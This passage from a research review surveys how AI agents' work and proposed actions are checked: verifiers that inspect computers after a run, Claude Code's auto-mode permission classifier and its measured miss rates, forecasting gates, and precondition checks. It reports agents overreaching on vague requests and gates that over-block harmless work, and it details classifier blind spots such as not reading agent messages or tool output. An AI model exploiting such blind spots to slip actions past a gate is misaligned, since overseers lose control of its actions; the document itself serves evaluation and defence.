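The judges in Li's main study had only the problem report and the patch. Other researchers have given judges more evidence or a better procedure for using it, and most have found that the judges made fewer errors.

Bodhwani and colleagues compared two kinds of judge on the same customer-service conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. One kind saw only the conversation and rated how satisfied a shopper would feel. Of the conversations it rated as satisfying, 32.7% had failed. The other kind also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and rated whether the agent had resolved the request. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed. The two kinds answered different questions, so the extra evidence can't explain the whole difference. But people who rated satisfaction did no better than the first kind of judge. In a separate sample of 150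 conversations, 57.3% had failed, and the rate was almost the same, 57.5%, among those that a panel of three people found satisfactory.

**Inspecting the computer afterward.** *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison because both of its verifiers used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. One was an ordinary judge that read the record of the run. The other could also inspect the phone or computer after the agent had finished. It first learned where the application kept its data and listed the requirements. It then chose what to check, for instance by reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. It never treated the agent's own claim to have finished as sufficient evidence, and it could decline to give a verdict if the evidence was inconclusive.

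| Test environment | False acceptance, reading only | False acceptance, inspecting | False rejection, reading only | False rejection, inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone apps | 15.4% | 7.7% | 30.3% | 12.1% |
| Desktop programs | 27.9% | 13.9% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 5.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The inspecting verifier gave no verdict in 18% to 30% of cases, which the table counts as rejections. This helps lower false acceptance, but so would simply rejecting more work. If that were the whole explanation, false rejection should have risen sharply, and it rose only slightly in one environment.

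Sun and colleagues also found that access alone was not enough. They had a model write a checking script for each task without first exploring the environment. These scripts had false-acceptance rates between 16.9% and 25.9%, close to those of the ordinary judge, because a script written this way can look for the data in the wrong place.

**Reading the application's data with fixed programs.** *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with hard-coded checks on 120 desktop tasks that people had also graded. The checks matched the human grades on 113 tasks, and the judge matched them on 95. The judge read the agent's actions to find the relevant steps, looked at the screenshots from those steps, and could request more, but some serious mistakes are hard to see in a screenshot. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring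 cells, which looks almost right on the screen but is plainly wrong in the file.

The checks needed many repairs to perform that well. In 450 trial tasks, Wei and colleagues traced 76 disagreements between the checks and a model's assessment to faults in the checks, and an automated procedure fixed 68 of them. Before the repairs, the checks agreed with people on the 120 tasks only 85.2% of the time, compared with 79% for the judge. So most of the checks' advantage came from the repairs, which relied on a model's assessment to help find the faults. The researchers also left 17 tasks out of their benchmark because no program could fully check them, including diagrams where an arrow had to connect the right boxes, so programmed checks can't replace a judge on tasks like these.

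**Searching all the screenshots.** Rosset and colleagues built a judge for web tasks called the Universal Verifier. It writes its scoring criteria from the task alone, so it can't fit them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and gives them priority over the agent's claims. A separate step looks for things nobody asked for, such as an extra warranty in the shopping cart.

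Measured against human labels, the Universal Verifier had a false-acceptance rate of 1% on a set of 140 trajectories and 8% on a set of 106. Two older judges, WebJudge and WebVoyager, had rates of 22% and 45% on the first set and 40% and 60% on the second, but they were running on older models. When Rosset and colleagues ran them on GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses, their rates dropped to 7% and 10% on the first set and 26% and 28% on the second. The Universal Verifier still did better, but much of the original difference came from its newer model.

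The 8% is probably the better guide, because the first author had refined the verifier over 32 experiments scored on the first set, while outside annotators labeled the second. The verifier also rejected 31% to 32% of the work that people considered successful.

The outside annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures the annotators had missed, but some annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. In the paper's analysis of these changes, the verifier's false-rejection rate was 62% when measured against the original verdicts and 35% against the revised ones.

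**Tracing the code step by step.** In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had a judge decide whether two patches would produce the same test results, without letting it run the project's code. To make the judge reason more carefully, they had it fill in a template that they call semi-formal reasoning. The judge had to state what each patch changed and trace what each test would do with each patch before deciding.

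In one example from Django, two patches tried to print a year as two digits. A judge reading the code in the ordinary way concluded that they were equivalent because it assumed `format()` was Python's standard function. The judge with the template looked up the name and found that the file defined its own `format()`, which expected a date and would crash if given a number.

On 200 patches, half of them correct, the judge using Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time after a single reading and 93% with the template. Letting it explore the project without the template raised accuracy only to 87%. The template roughly doubled the number of steps. On a harder set of 170 pairs, Ugare and Chandra raised accuracy from 78% to 89%. In about half of the remaining errors, the judge missed a real difference, often because it had not followed every path through the code.

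### Why these results don't form a ranking

| Study | What the judge could see | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Problem report and patch | Project tests | False acceptance 40% to 66%, false rejection 10% to 22% |
| Ugare and Chandra | Patch, correct patch, test code and whole project | Project tests | 93% of verdicts right |
| Wei and colleagues | Agent's actions and selected screenshots | Human graders | 79% of verdicts right |
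| Sun and colleagues | Files, databases and screens after the run | Checking programs | False acceptance 5% to 14%, false rejection 12% to 40% |
| Rosset and colleagues | Screenshots, actions and closing message | Human labels | False acceptance 1% to 8%, false rejection 31% to 32% |

Careful tracing gave the right verdict 93% of the time in Ugare and Chandra's study, while Li's median error rates work out to roughly 60% to 69% of verdicts right on a half-and-half mix of correct and wrong patches. Most of this gap probably arises because the judge in Ugare and Chandra's study could see the maintainers' correct patch, which people rarely have when they need a judge. With that patch to compare against, the simplest version of the judge, a single reading with no access to the project, was already right 86% of the time, and a program that only measured how similar the text of the two patches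 was, with no language model, got 73%. The table therefore doesn't show that careful tracing has solved the problem Li found in code.

The agent being judged also matters. Rosset and colleagues measured their low false-acceptance rates on the work of Fara-7B, a small model. If the pattern in Li's data also holds for web tasks, the same verifier would accept more of a stronger agent's failures. The choice of reference affects the rates too, since human graders and tests disagree about what counts as success. Comparisons within each study are more informative than comparisons between studies, and Sun and colleagues' is the most useful because they kept the model and the reference the same.

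Their result also depends on the deciding fact being somewhere on the computer, which it would not be for the unused backups.

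## Judging a proposed action before it happens

A gate is a check that must approve an action before an agent can carry it out. Unlike a judge of finished work, a gate has no patch or final screen to examine. It has to predict what the action would do, and decide whether the user would agree to it, from the request, the proposed command and perhaps some facts about the surroundings.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

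Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve most commands. People who see many such requests tend to stop reading them, so Anthropic built auto mode, in which a second language model, called the classifier, does most of the approving. Auto mode became the default on individual and team subscriptions in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

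Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order for deciding on each action, and the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. **Fixed rules.** The user or their organization can list commands that always run, never run or always need a person's approval. No language model is involved. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any command, because the classifier would otherwise never see the most dangerous commands.
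2. **Routine actions.** The gate approves most actions that only read information, and some everyday work inside the project folder.
3. **The classifier.** Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands that change something outside the project.
4. **The response.** An approved action runs. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and continues working.

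The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's own messages, because the agent might argue for its action, for instance by claiming to own a file it wants to delete. It also doesn't read the tools' output, because a file or web page could contain misleading text. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases where the agent had overreached. Without either, though, the classifier can't always check the basis for an action. If the agent wants to cancel job "abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

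The classifier has two stages. The first decides whether to allow or block an action without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Allowed actions run immediately. If the first stage blocks an action, the second reads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, which saves the computation the second would need.

Anthropic's configuration guide also ranks the classifier's rules. A few blocks are absolute, but a listed exception or a user's request for that exact action can lift the others. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Such permission normally covers one action. If the user says "don't push", that applies until the user withdraws it, although the software can lose the instruction when it condenses a long conversation.

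After a block, the agent must look for a safer approach rather than a way around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In the first version, an unattended run ended at this point because there was nobody to ask. Now the agent continues without running the blocked action.

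The default rules block mass deletion in cloud storage, so they would probably block the proposal to delete the 1,000 unused backups if the user had asked only for lower costs. If the user had told the agent to delete those backups, the classifier would have good reason to allow it. Either way, this check wouldn't establish whether anybody needs the backups, because it mostly tests for permission, and people sometimes permit things they later regret.

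### What the first error rates can support

When Anthropic first described auto mode, it published error rates for 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work and for 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false rejections, but it also lets through more of the overreaching actions. Anthropic accepted this because false rejections add up over a long session. If each of 200 harmless calls has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one false rejection is

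$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{200} \approx 0.55.$$

At 8.5%, the same session would have about 17 of them. This is also why a block lets the agent try again instead of ending the session.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 overreaching actions, of which the classifier missed nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample is also too small to judge most improvements. If a new version missed only five of the same 52 actions, the difference could still be due to chance.

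The interval also assumes that the 52 actions are a random sample, and they aren't. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward. Overreaching actions that nobody noticed could not be included, and a classifier may well miss the same ones that people miss. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to compare versions of the classifier's input, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, whereas the current default is Claude Sonnet 5 with different rules. The 17% is good evidence that the first version missed a substantial share of overreaching actions, but it doesn't measure the current version's miss rate.

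If 200 of every 100,000 actions overreached (an invented rate), the gate would let through 34 of the 200, or between 18 and 60 given the confidence interval. It would block the other 166, along with about 400 harmless actions, so roughly 70% of its blocks would be false alarms.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as consent to a force-push. By contrast, it missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside the company, where the action itself looks suspicious. The two sets differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the gap suggests that judging permission is harder than recognizing danger.

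### Why unclear scope is harder than obvious danger

Anthropic warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate* by writing 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, canceling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some requests named the target exactly. Others were vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", or covered a range of tickets that included other people's jobs. Half the requests concerned a low-impact environment and half a shared or production one.

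The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. For each request, the researchers had a fixed list of permitted targets, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. Claude Opus worked out what each action affected and, rather than using its own idea of what is dangerous, labeled the action safe if all its targets were on the list. A person independently labeled 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44.

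| | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were of types that the gate approved without running the classifier. As the second row shows, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the safe ones, so its verdicts did not help distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones on these requests.

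The gate did respond to apparent danger. It blocked 11.9% of unsafe actions in the low-impact environment and 25.3% in the high-impact one, but the share of safe actions it blocked rose even more, from 9.2% to 34.8%. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with the gate and 29.7% without it.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81.0% error rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The difference shows how strongly a gate's error rate depends on the requests people make.

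A classifier can flag a force-push as dangerous from the command alone. But a command to cancel job 4819 looks the same whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague, so judging it requires knowing who owns the job and whether the user meant to include other people's jobs.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tried to find out which of these pieces was missing. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's gate approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The researchers then resubmitted the 143 out-of-scope actions from these runs to the gates, along with permitted actions, changing one thing at a time.

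Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. Codex's gate let through 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions with a stronger model, compared with 77 with the usual one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused every second-stage request and the gate blocks any action that gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false rejections rose from 23 to 134.

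Giving the models more information didn't help by itself either. Several models using a common checking procedure approved 58% of the out-of-scope actions. Adding the tools' output brought this to 62%, and adding the current owner and status of each target brought it to 59%.

Stating the scope helped a great deal. The researchers added one statement to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files that were in the development area, were owned by a user called alex, and belonged to a certain part of the software.

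| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The first column differs slightly from the earlier rates because the gates don't always give the same verdict twice.)

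The explanation is that 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that was in neither the request nor what the tools had returned. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague doesn't rule out acting on it unless something limits the request to the user's own jobs. Ji and colleagues describe their labels as a mechanical application of what each request said, but if their results resemble Yang's, many of the gate errors behind the earlier 81.0% were failures to guess an unstated rule. A cautious gate could still have refused or asked, but even a more capable model would have little information to decide with when only the user knows the deciding fact.

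The tools' output became useful once the scope was clear. In the common procedure, stating the scope cut false acceptance to 9%, and adding the tools' output cut it to 2%. The effect was largest for canceling jobs by number, where false acceptance fell from 60% to 4%, because a job number doesn't identify the job's owner. So hiding tool output from the classifier, as Claude Code does, makes false acceptance more likely for this kind of action.

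Codex's gate made a different sort of mistake, approving some actions because their risk seemed modest even though it had rated their authorization low. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating but still approved 16 of them. For 15 of these, its explanation mentioned that the effect was small, limited or reversible.

Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. A user writing from memory may forget a restriction, and the study didn't test partial statements. Still, the agents also behaved better when they were told the limits. In 384 complete reruns with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

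Agents rarely hold back when a request doesn't set clear limits. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five combinations of agent and model 2,208 differently worded requests, with no gate to review the actions. A program, rather than a model, labeled the results by checking what changed in each run against a handwritten list of what should and shouldn't change. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, it affected the wrong target or did more than it should have. Unclear targets were the main cause of wrong-target actions, and hints that the system was shared or the damage permanent barely made the agents more hesitant. A vague request therefore makes bad proposals more common and the gate's verdicts less informative.

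### From single actions to whole tasks

An agent can overreach even when the request is clear. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) pairs ordinary instructions with a danger in the state of the computer, such as a file that the obvious shortcut would overwrite. The benchmark has 324 proposed actions in desktop programs. For each one, the gate receives the action, the user's instruction, a screenshot and a structured description of the screen, and must classify the action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. People assigned the correct labels from the same information.

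The best model was right 79.9% of the time, but its accuracy dropped substantially on actions from tasks where the researchers had planted a hazard. These actions matter most for the second half of the study, in which an agent worked through 45 complete tasks that each had a planted hazard and a safe solution.

| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 62.2% | 37.8% |
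| Agent with the best gate | 62.2% | 33.3% |

With the gate, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 and safe completions stayed at 28. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

The mix of examples behind the 79.9% probably helps explain the weak effect. Of the benchmark's 128 unsafe actions, 88 came from a model that the researchers had instructed to propose something unsafe. Only 21 came from agents that ran into a planted hazard while working, where the unsafe action looks like a sensible shortcut.

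Another possible reason is repetition. If a gate lets through a share $\alpha$ of unsafe attempts and the agent makes $k$ of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k,$$

assuming that the gate's errors are independent. With $\alpha$ at 20%, three attempts give a 49% chance. Real errors probably aren't independent, since a gate that misjudges one shortcut may misjudge a similar one again. And blocking the unsafe route doesn't show the agent the safe one, so it may simply fail to finish the task.

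### Forecasting what an action will do

Some gates try to predict the result of an action that cannot be tested. They use a world model, which predicts how an action would change the agent's surroundings. In the gates considered here, the world model is a language model that reads the situation, the proposed action and the safety rules, then returns a judgment of the risk with an explanation. For example, if an agent is about to publish a report, the model might predict that publishing it would break a privacy rule because the draft still contains customers' names.

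Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three levels of involvement:

- With no forecast, the agent chooses its action alone.
- With optional forecasts, the agent can ask for a prediction and then do as it likes.
- With binding forecasts, the gate checks each eligible action and blocks it if the forecast is bad. The agent then proposes something else, which the gate checks again.

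The tests used agents based on four models, and each agent's model also made the forecasts. One set of tasks was digital office work, scored from 0 to 100 on how well the agent kept to its permissions and other boundaries. The other was simulated household tasks, measured by the share that the agent demonstrably completed safely.

| Model | Digital safety score: none | Optional | Binding | Household safe completion: none | Optional | Binding |
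|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Binding forecasts raised the digital safety score for all four models. In the household tasks, they helped Gemini a lot but made the other three slightly or clearly worse. Optional forecasts made little difference in most cases and lowered the digital score for two models.

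The improvements required many more tokens (the units of text that models process). Binding forecasts used about 6.3 times as many as working without forecasts in the digital tasks, and about 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. GLM's completion score in the digital tasks also fell by 8.4 points and GPT's by 4.7, while Gemini's hardly changed.

Optional forecasts may have helped so little because the agents used them badly. In the digital tasks, agents asked for at least one forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten forecasts, but the researchers recorded a correction from unsafe to safe in at most 20% of cases. In one run, an agent received a forecast of zero risk and published its document without checking further. The forecast may have done harm by making the agent more confident.

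Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately by having seven models predict which later actions in recorded runs would break a rule. The forecasts covered up to six actions in digital tasks and three in household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first. Several models found a much smaller share of the risky actions when they had to look past the proposed action, although the decline wasn't steady and some models declined less than others.

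Overall accuracy often hid this problem. If five actions in 100 are risky, a forecaster that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time but finds none of the risky ones.

The test is demanding because, to predict whether the fourth action will break a rule, the forecaster has to guess what the agent will do next as well as what its actions will cause. But a gate meant to stop an agent several steps before the damage has to make the same guess.

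In another experiment, the researchers tampered with the binding forecasts that Qwen3.5-27B received in the digital tasks. When they replaced the explanation with unrelated text and removed the advice, the safety score rose 3.5 points to 88.6, but the task completion score fell 10.5 points to 71.9.

In four of the five kinds of tampering, including this one, the researchers kept the judgment of whether the action was risky and changed only what surrounded it. The gate could still block an action on the basis of the real forecast, so the result doesn't show that the forecasts were worthless. It does imply that the safety gain didn't depend on the agent understanding why an action was dangerous. Being blocked and having to propose something else seems to have been enough. The explanation was apparently more useful for getting the work done, since without it the agent knew that it had to change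 course but not how.

The fifth kind of tampering reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked actions forecast to be safe and allowed those forecast to be risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, the highest the researchers report for this model, and the completion score fell to 13.7. This is probably because most actions in ordinary work are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of them, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A gate can therefore score well on safety by stopping work indiscriminately. It would be useful to compare the gate with one that blocks the same share of actions at random, because only an improvement over the random gate would show that the forecasts identify the right actions to block.

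Better forecasts of single actions might not improve safety much. When the researchers replaced the forecast with the real result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment, Qwen's safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. Each check covered only the proposed action, and the agent still broke rules later in the task.

Seeing the result made a much bigger difference in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used 102 pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but the command destroyed something in one and was harmless in the other. The same model decided each time whether to allow the command, but it was given different information.

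| What the gate had besides the conversation | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks where it blocked the command |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A forecast of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The effects observed in a sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The forecast prevented most of the harm, but it left the gate's confidence so low that the gate still blocked most of the harmless commands. Observation removed nearly all of those false rejections. The last two rows differ in harm by only four tasks out of 102, and the researchers ran each task once, so this difference doesn't show that forecasts are safer.

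These tasks were well suited to observation because the harm, a changed or missing file, was visible as soon as the command ran. The harm from deleting a backup might not be visible until somebody needs the backup months later.

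## Partial checks and proxy measures

A model that judges a proposed action as a whole has to answer several questions at once. A short program can answer some of them exactly, which leaves fewer for the model to judge.

### Splitting a rule into conditions

Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Comparing two timestamps shows whether the disclosure went out in time, but deciding whether a conflict is material, meaning important enough to matter to the people relying on the firm, takes judgment. If an adviser recommends shares in a company where his sister works, whether the conflict is material may depend on her job, the size of the recommendation and what the client already knows.

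Whoever splits the rule can make two kinds of mistake. One is to give a program a condition it can't properly check, which Rhodes calls over-claiming. A program given the "material" condition can do little more than look for some mention of a conflict, so it passes every disclosure that contains one. Under-claiming is the opposite mistake, such as paying for a model to compare two dates. The wasted money shows up on the bill, whereas over-claiming is harder to notice because the approvals it produces look like any others.

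Long rules are harder to split correctly because one misplaced condition can make the verdict on the whole rule wrong. If each condition independently has a 95% chance of being placed correctly, the chance of placing all the conditions in a ten-condition rule correctly is only about 60%.

### Checks before an action runs

Before an action runs, a precondition check tests whether the things the action depends on are in place. *Look Before You Leap* measures how well such checks work on shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and code edits.

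The command benchmark contains 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones. Its verifier checks whether the named program exists, whether the command is grammatical, and whether the program accepts the options given. It looks up the options in the program's help text.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, grammar | 50.0% | 0% |
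| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, with no verdict on one ambiguous kind of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

Every false rejection came from the options check, usually because the help text was incomplete or hard for the verifier to read. The improvement in the last row comes from declining to judge the ambiguous kind of option. This could not make the verifier miss any of the benchmark's invalid commands, because none of them contained such an option, but it might make the verifier miss real mistakes.

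The benchmark also has a far higher proportion of invalid commands than an agent is likely to produce. If 20 of every 1,000 commands were invalid, the last version would catch about 19 of them and block about 69 valid ones. The paper therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the two exact checks, and giving a warning when an option looks suspicious.

A code edit that identifies its location by line number can corrupt a file that has changed. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52, but somebody has since added a line near the top of the file, the edit overwrites the wrong lines without raising an error. In the benchmark, a one-line shift made 99.1% of line-number edits silently corrupt the file. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never did this, because if the text had changed, the edit failed and the agent could try again.

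The paper also tests a guard that rejects an edit unless it finds one clear match. With this guard, only one of 8,320 trials ended in a silent error. But when the file had changed, the guard correctly applied 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a looser method that accepted approximate matches.

*Look Before You Leap* suggests extending the approach to other actions but doesn't test these extensions. A program could check whether a file exists and is writable, whether a request to another service matches the format that service expects, or whether a database change follows the database's rules before making the change permanent.

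A dry run, a related precaution, reports what a command would do without doing it. For the 1,000 unused backups, it could list every file the command would delete, and a program could compare that list with the one somebody approved. The search results can change after approval, so deleting the exact files on the approved list is safer than repeating the search.

None of these checks shows that the action is a good idea. *Look Before You Leap* states that its method cannot catch a valid command with a harmful effect, and a correctly written command to delete the backups would pass every check described here. The errors studied in the paper were also artificial. Its small sample of real model output, 42 commands and nine edits, contained no invalid ones, so the paper doesn't show how often agents make the mistakes that the checks catch.

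### Whether a model can do the splitting

A company can sort its own rules by hand once, but an agent in finance or medicine may face thousands of rules written by others. One alternative is to have a model decide which conditions in those rules a program can check. Rhodes tested this with four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B), each of which labeled 832 conditions as checkable or as needing judgment.

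Rhodes measures agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of conditions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, two models that each call half the conditions checkable would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6.

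Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers. Part of the drop comes from kappa itself, which can't reach 1 when one model classifies far more conditions as checkable than another does. But raw disagreement was high too, and at least one model differed from the others on 65% of the AI Act conditions and 52% of the FINRA ones.

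The models also made different kinds of errors on this text. Llama classified 37% of the judgment conditions as checkable. GPT-4o did so for only 1%, but it sent 74% of the checkable conditions to a judge. GPT-4o was not consistently the safer choice, because on 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, it classified 71% of the judgment conditions as checkable. This was the highest rate of the four models, and the others ranged from 29% to 62%.

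Rhodes explains this by saying that an agent's own rules sound mechanical. One of them forbids the agent to set a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The agent itself fills in the field, so reading it with a program can show only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented. The field name nevertheless makes the check look like a simple lookup.

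One objection is that many of these conditions are ambiguous, so people would disagree about them too. Rhodes replies that the models gave confident, opposite answers rather than expressing doubt, but this is weak evidence because the instructions didn't let them do so. It is more telling that Claude Opus changed its label on 33% of the disputed conditions when Rhodes reworded only the surrounding text, compared with 5% of the clear ones. GPT-4o's rates were 44% and 7%. The other two models showed no clear difference.

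More detailed instructions made the models agree more often without making them reliable. With a decision procedure and worked examples, they all gave the same label to each of 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disputed, but only 57.7% of those labels were correct. Labeling all 71 as checkable would have been correct for 74.6% of them.

The evidence has large gaps. A language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. When Rhodes repeated the test on 53 FINRA rules that a person labeled, agreement was again low (0.34 to 0.48), but all four models erred mainly by sending too much to a judge. The finding that models lean in opposite directions may therefore depend on how someone divides the rules. The credit agent's rules included only 24 judgment conditions, so the 71% is imprecise. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old, and the study doesn't show how current models would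 do.

### Testing the check instead of trusting the label

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER, which tests the program that a condition would need before relying on it:

1. Several models label the condition. Those that every model calls checkable go to the front of the queue, but this does not yet count as approval.
2. A model writes a check for the condition. The check names the facts it needs from the record of the action and applies a fixed rule to them, such as a comparison or a count.
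3. The procedure rejects a check that only restates the original question. For example, a check that asks a model to fill in "agent gave restructuring advice: yes or no" leaves the whole judgment to that model.
4. It rejects a check that depends on fields the agent can write. This excludes the consent field.
5. It changes the facts in the record. If no change ever alters the verdict, the check isn't testing anything.
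6. It rewords the record without changing the facts, and rejects the check if its verdict changes too often.

A check that passes every step replaces the judge for that condition. Everything else goes to a judge.

Rhodes first tried a simpler test, accepting a check if its verdicts matched those of a model acting as a judge. This showed whether the check could reproduce the judge's answers, but a judge can answer consistently even when the question requires judgment. As agreement increased, the share of conditions that were truly checkable varied between 56% and 79% rather than rising steadily.

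COVER's results are modest. All four models classified 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions as checkable, seven of them wrongly. COVER accepted 20, three of them wrongly. The error rate among accepted conditions was therefore almost the same (17% when relying on the models' agreement and 15% with COVER), but COVER passed less than half as many conditions to programs. Rhodes acknowledges that COVER missed the study's target. The test also used only 36 invented records of agent actions.

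A check that passes may cover only part of its condition. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, but the check a model wrote for it covered only one. When rules seldom change, it seems safer for people to split them into parts in advance and to test each check on a case that should fail, as Shi and colleagues recommend for finished work.

### Using written guidelines when outcomes arrive late

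Professional guidelines can help with the conditions that still need judgment, because following them can serve as a proxy for the outcome. It may take weeks to learn whether a patient recovers, but a verifier can check immediately whether an agent ordered the recommended scan before making its diagnosis.

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, tested this on agents that diagnosed patients from hospital records. The patients had one of three abdominal diseases: diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis. The agent requested examinations one at a time and then gave a diagnosis. The verifier works as follows:

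1. It retrieves one or more guidelines for the disease that the agent diagnosed.
2. For each of the agent's steps, a model judges whether the step fits the guideline. The probability that it gives to "yes" is the step's score, $s_t$.
3. The verifier adds up the scores, giving later steps more weight.
4. It converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct, using a formula fitted to 100 trajectories whose diagnoses were already known to be right or wrong.
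5. If the result is uncertain, it retrieves another guideline and also scores the steps against guidelines for two competing diagnoses. If the steps fit a competing diagnosis well, the verifier becomes less confident.

With a single guideline, the total after $T$ steps is

$$S_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} 0.5^{\,T-t}\,\log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}.$$

A score above 0.5 adds support, a score below 0.5 reduces it, and a score of 0.5 has no effect. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 contribute about 0.35, 0 and 2.20, for a total of about 2.5.

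Zhang and colleagues evaluated 2,000 trajectories from each of two agents, with equal numbers of right and wrong diagnoses. The table shows how each addition to the verifier changed the results for the smaller agent, Qwen2.5-7B, which also made the verifier's judgments. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the verifier used | AUROC | Wrong diagnoses among the half it trusted most |
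|---|---|---|
| Case and final diagnosis | 0.65 | 39.3% |
| Agent's steps as well | 0.69 | 35.0% |
| One guideline as well | 0.79 | 27.6% |
| Separate scores for each step, added up | 0.85 | 23.7% |
| Total converted into a fitted probability | 0.86 | 23.8% |
| Three guidelines | 0.91 | 16.8% |
| Three guidelines and the extra checks | 0.95 | 13.0% |

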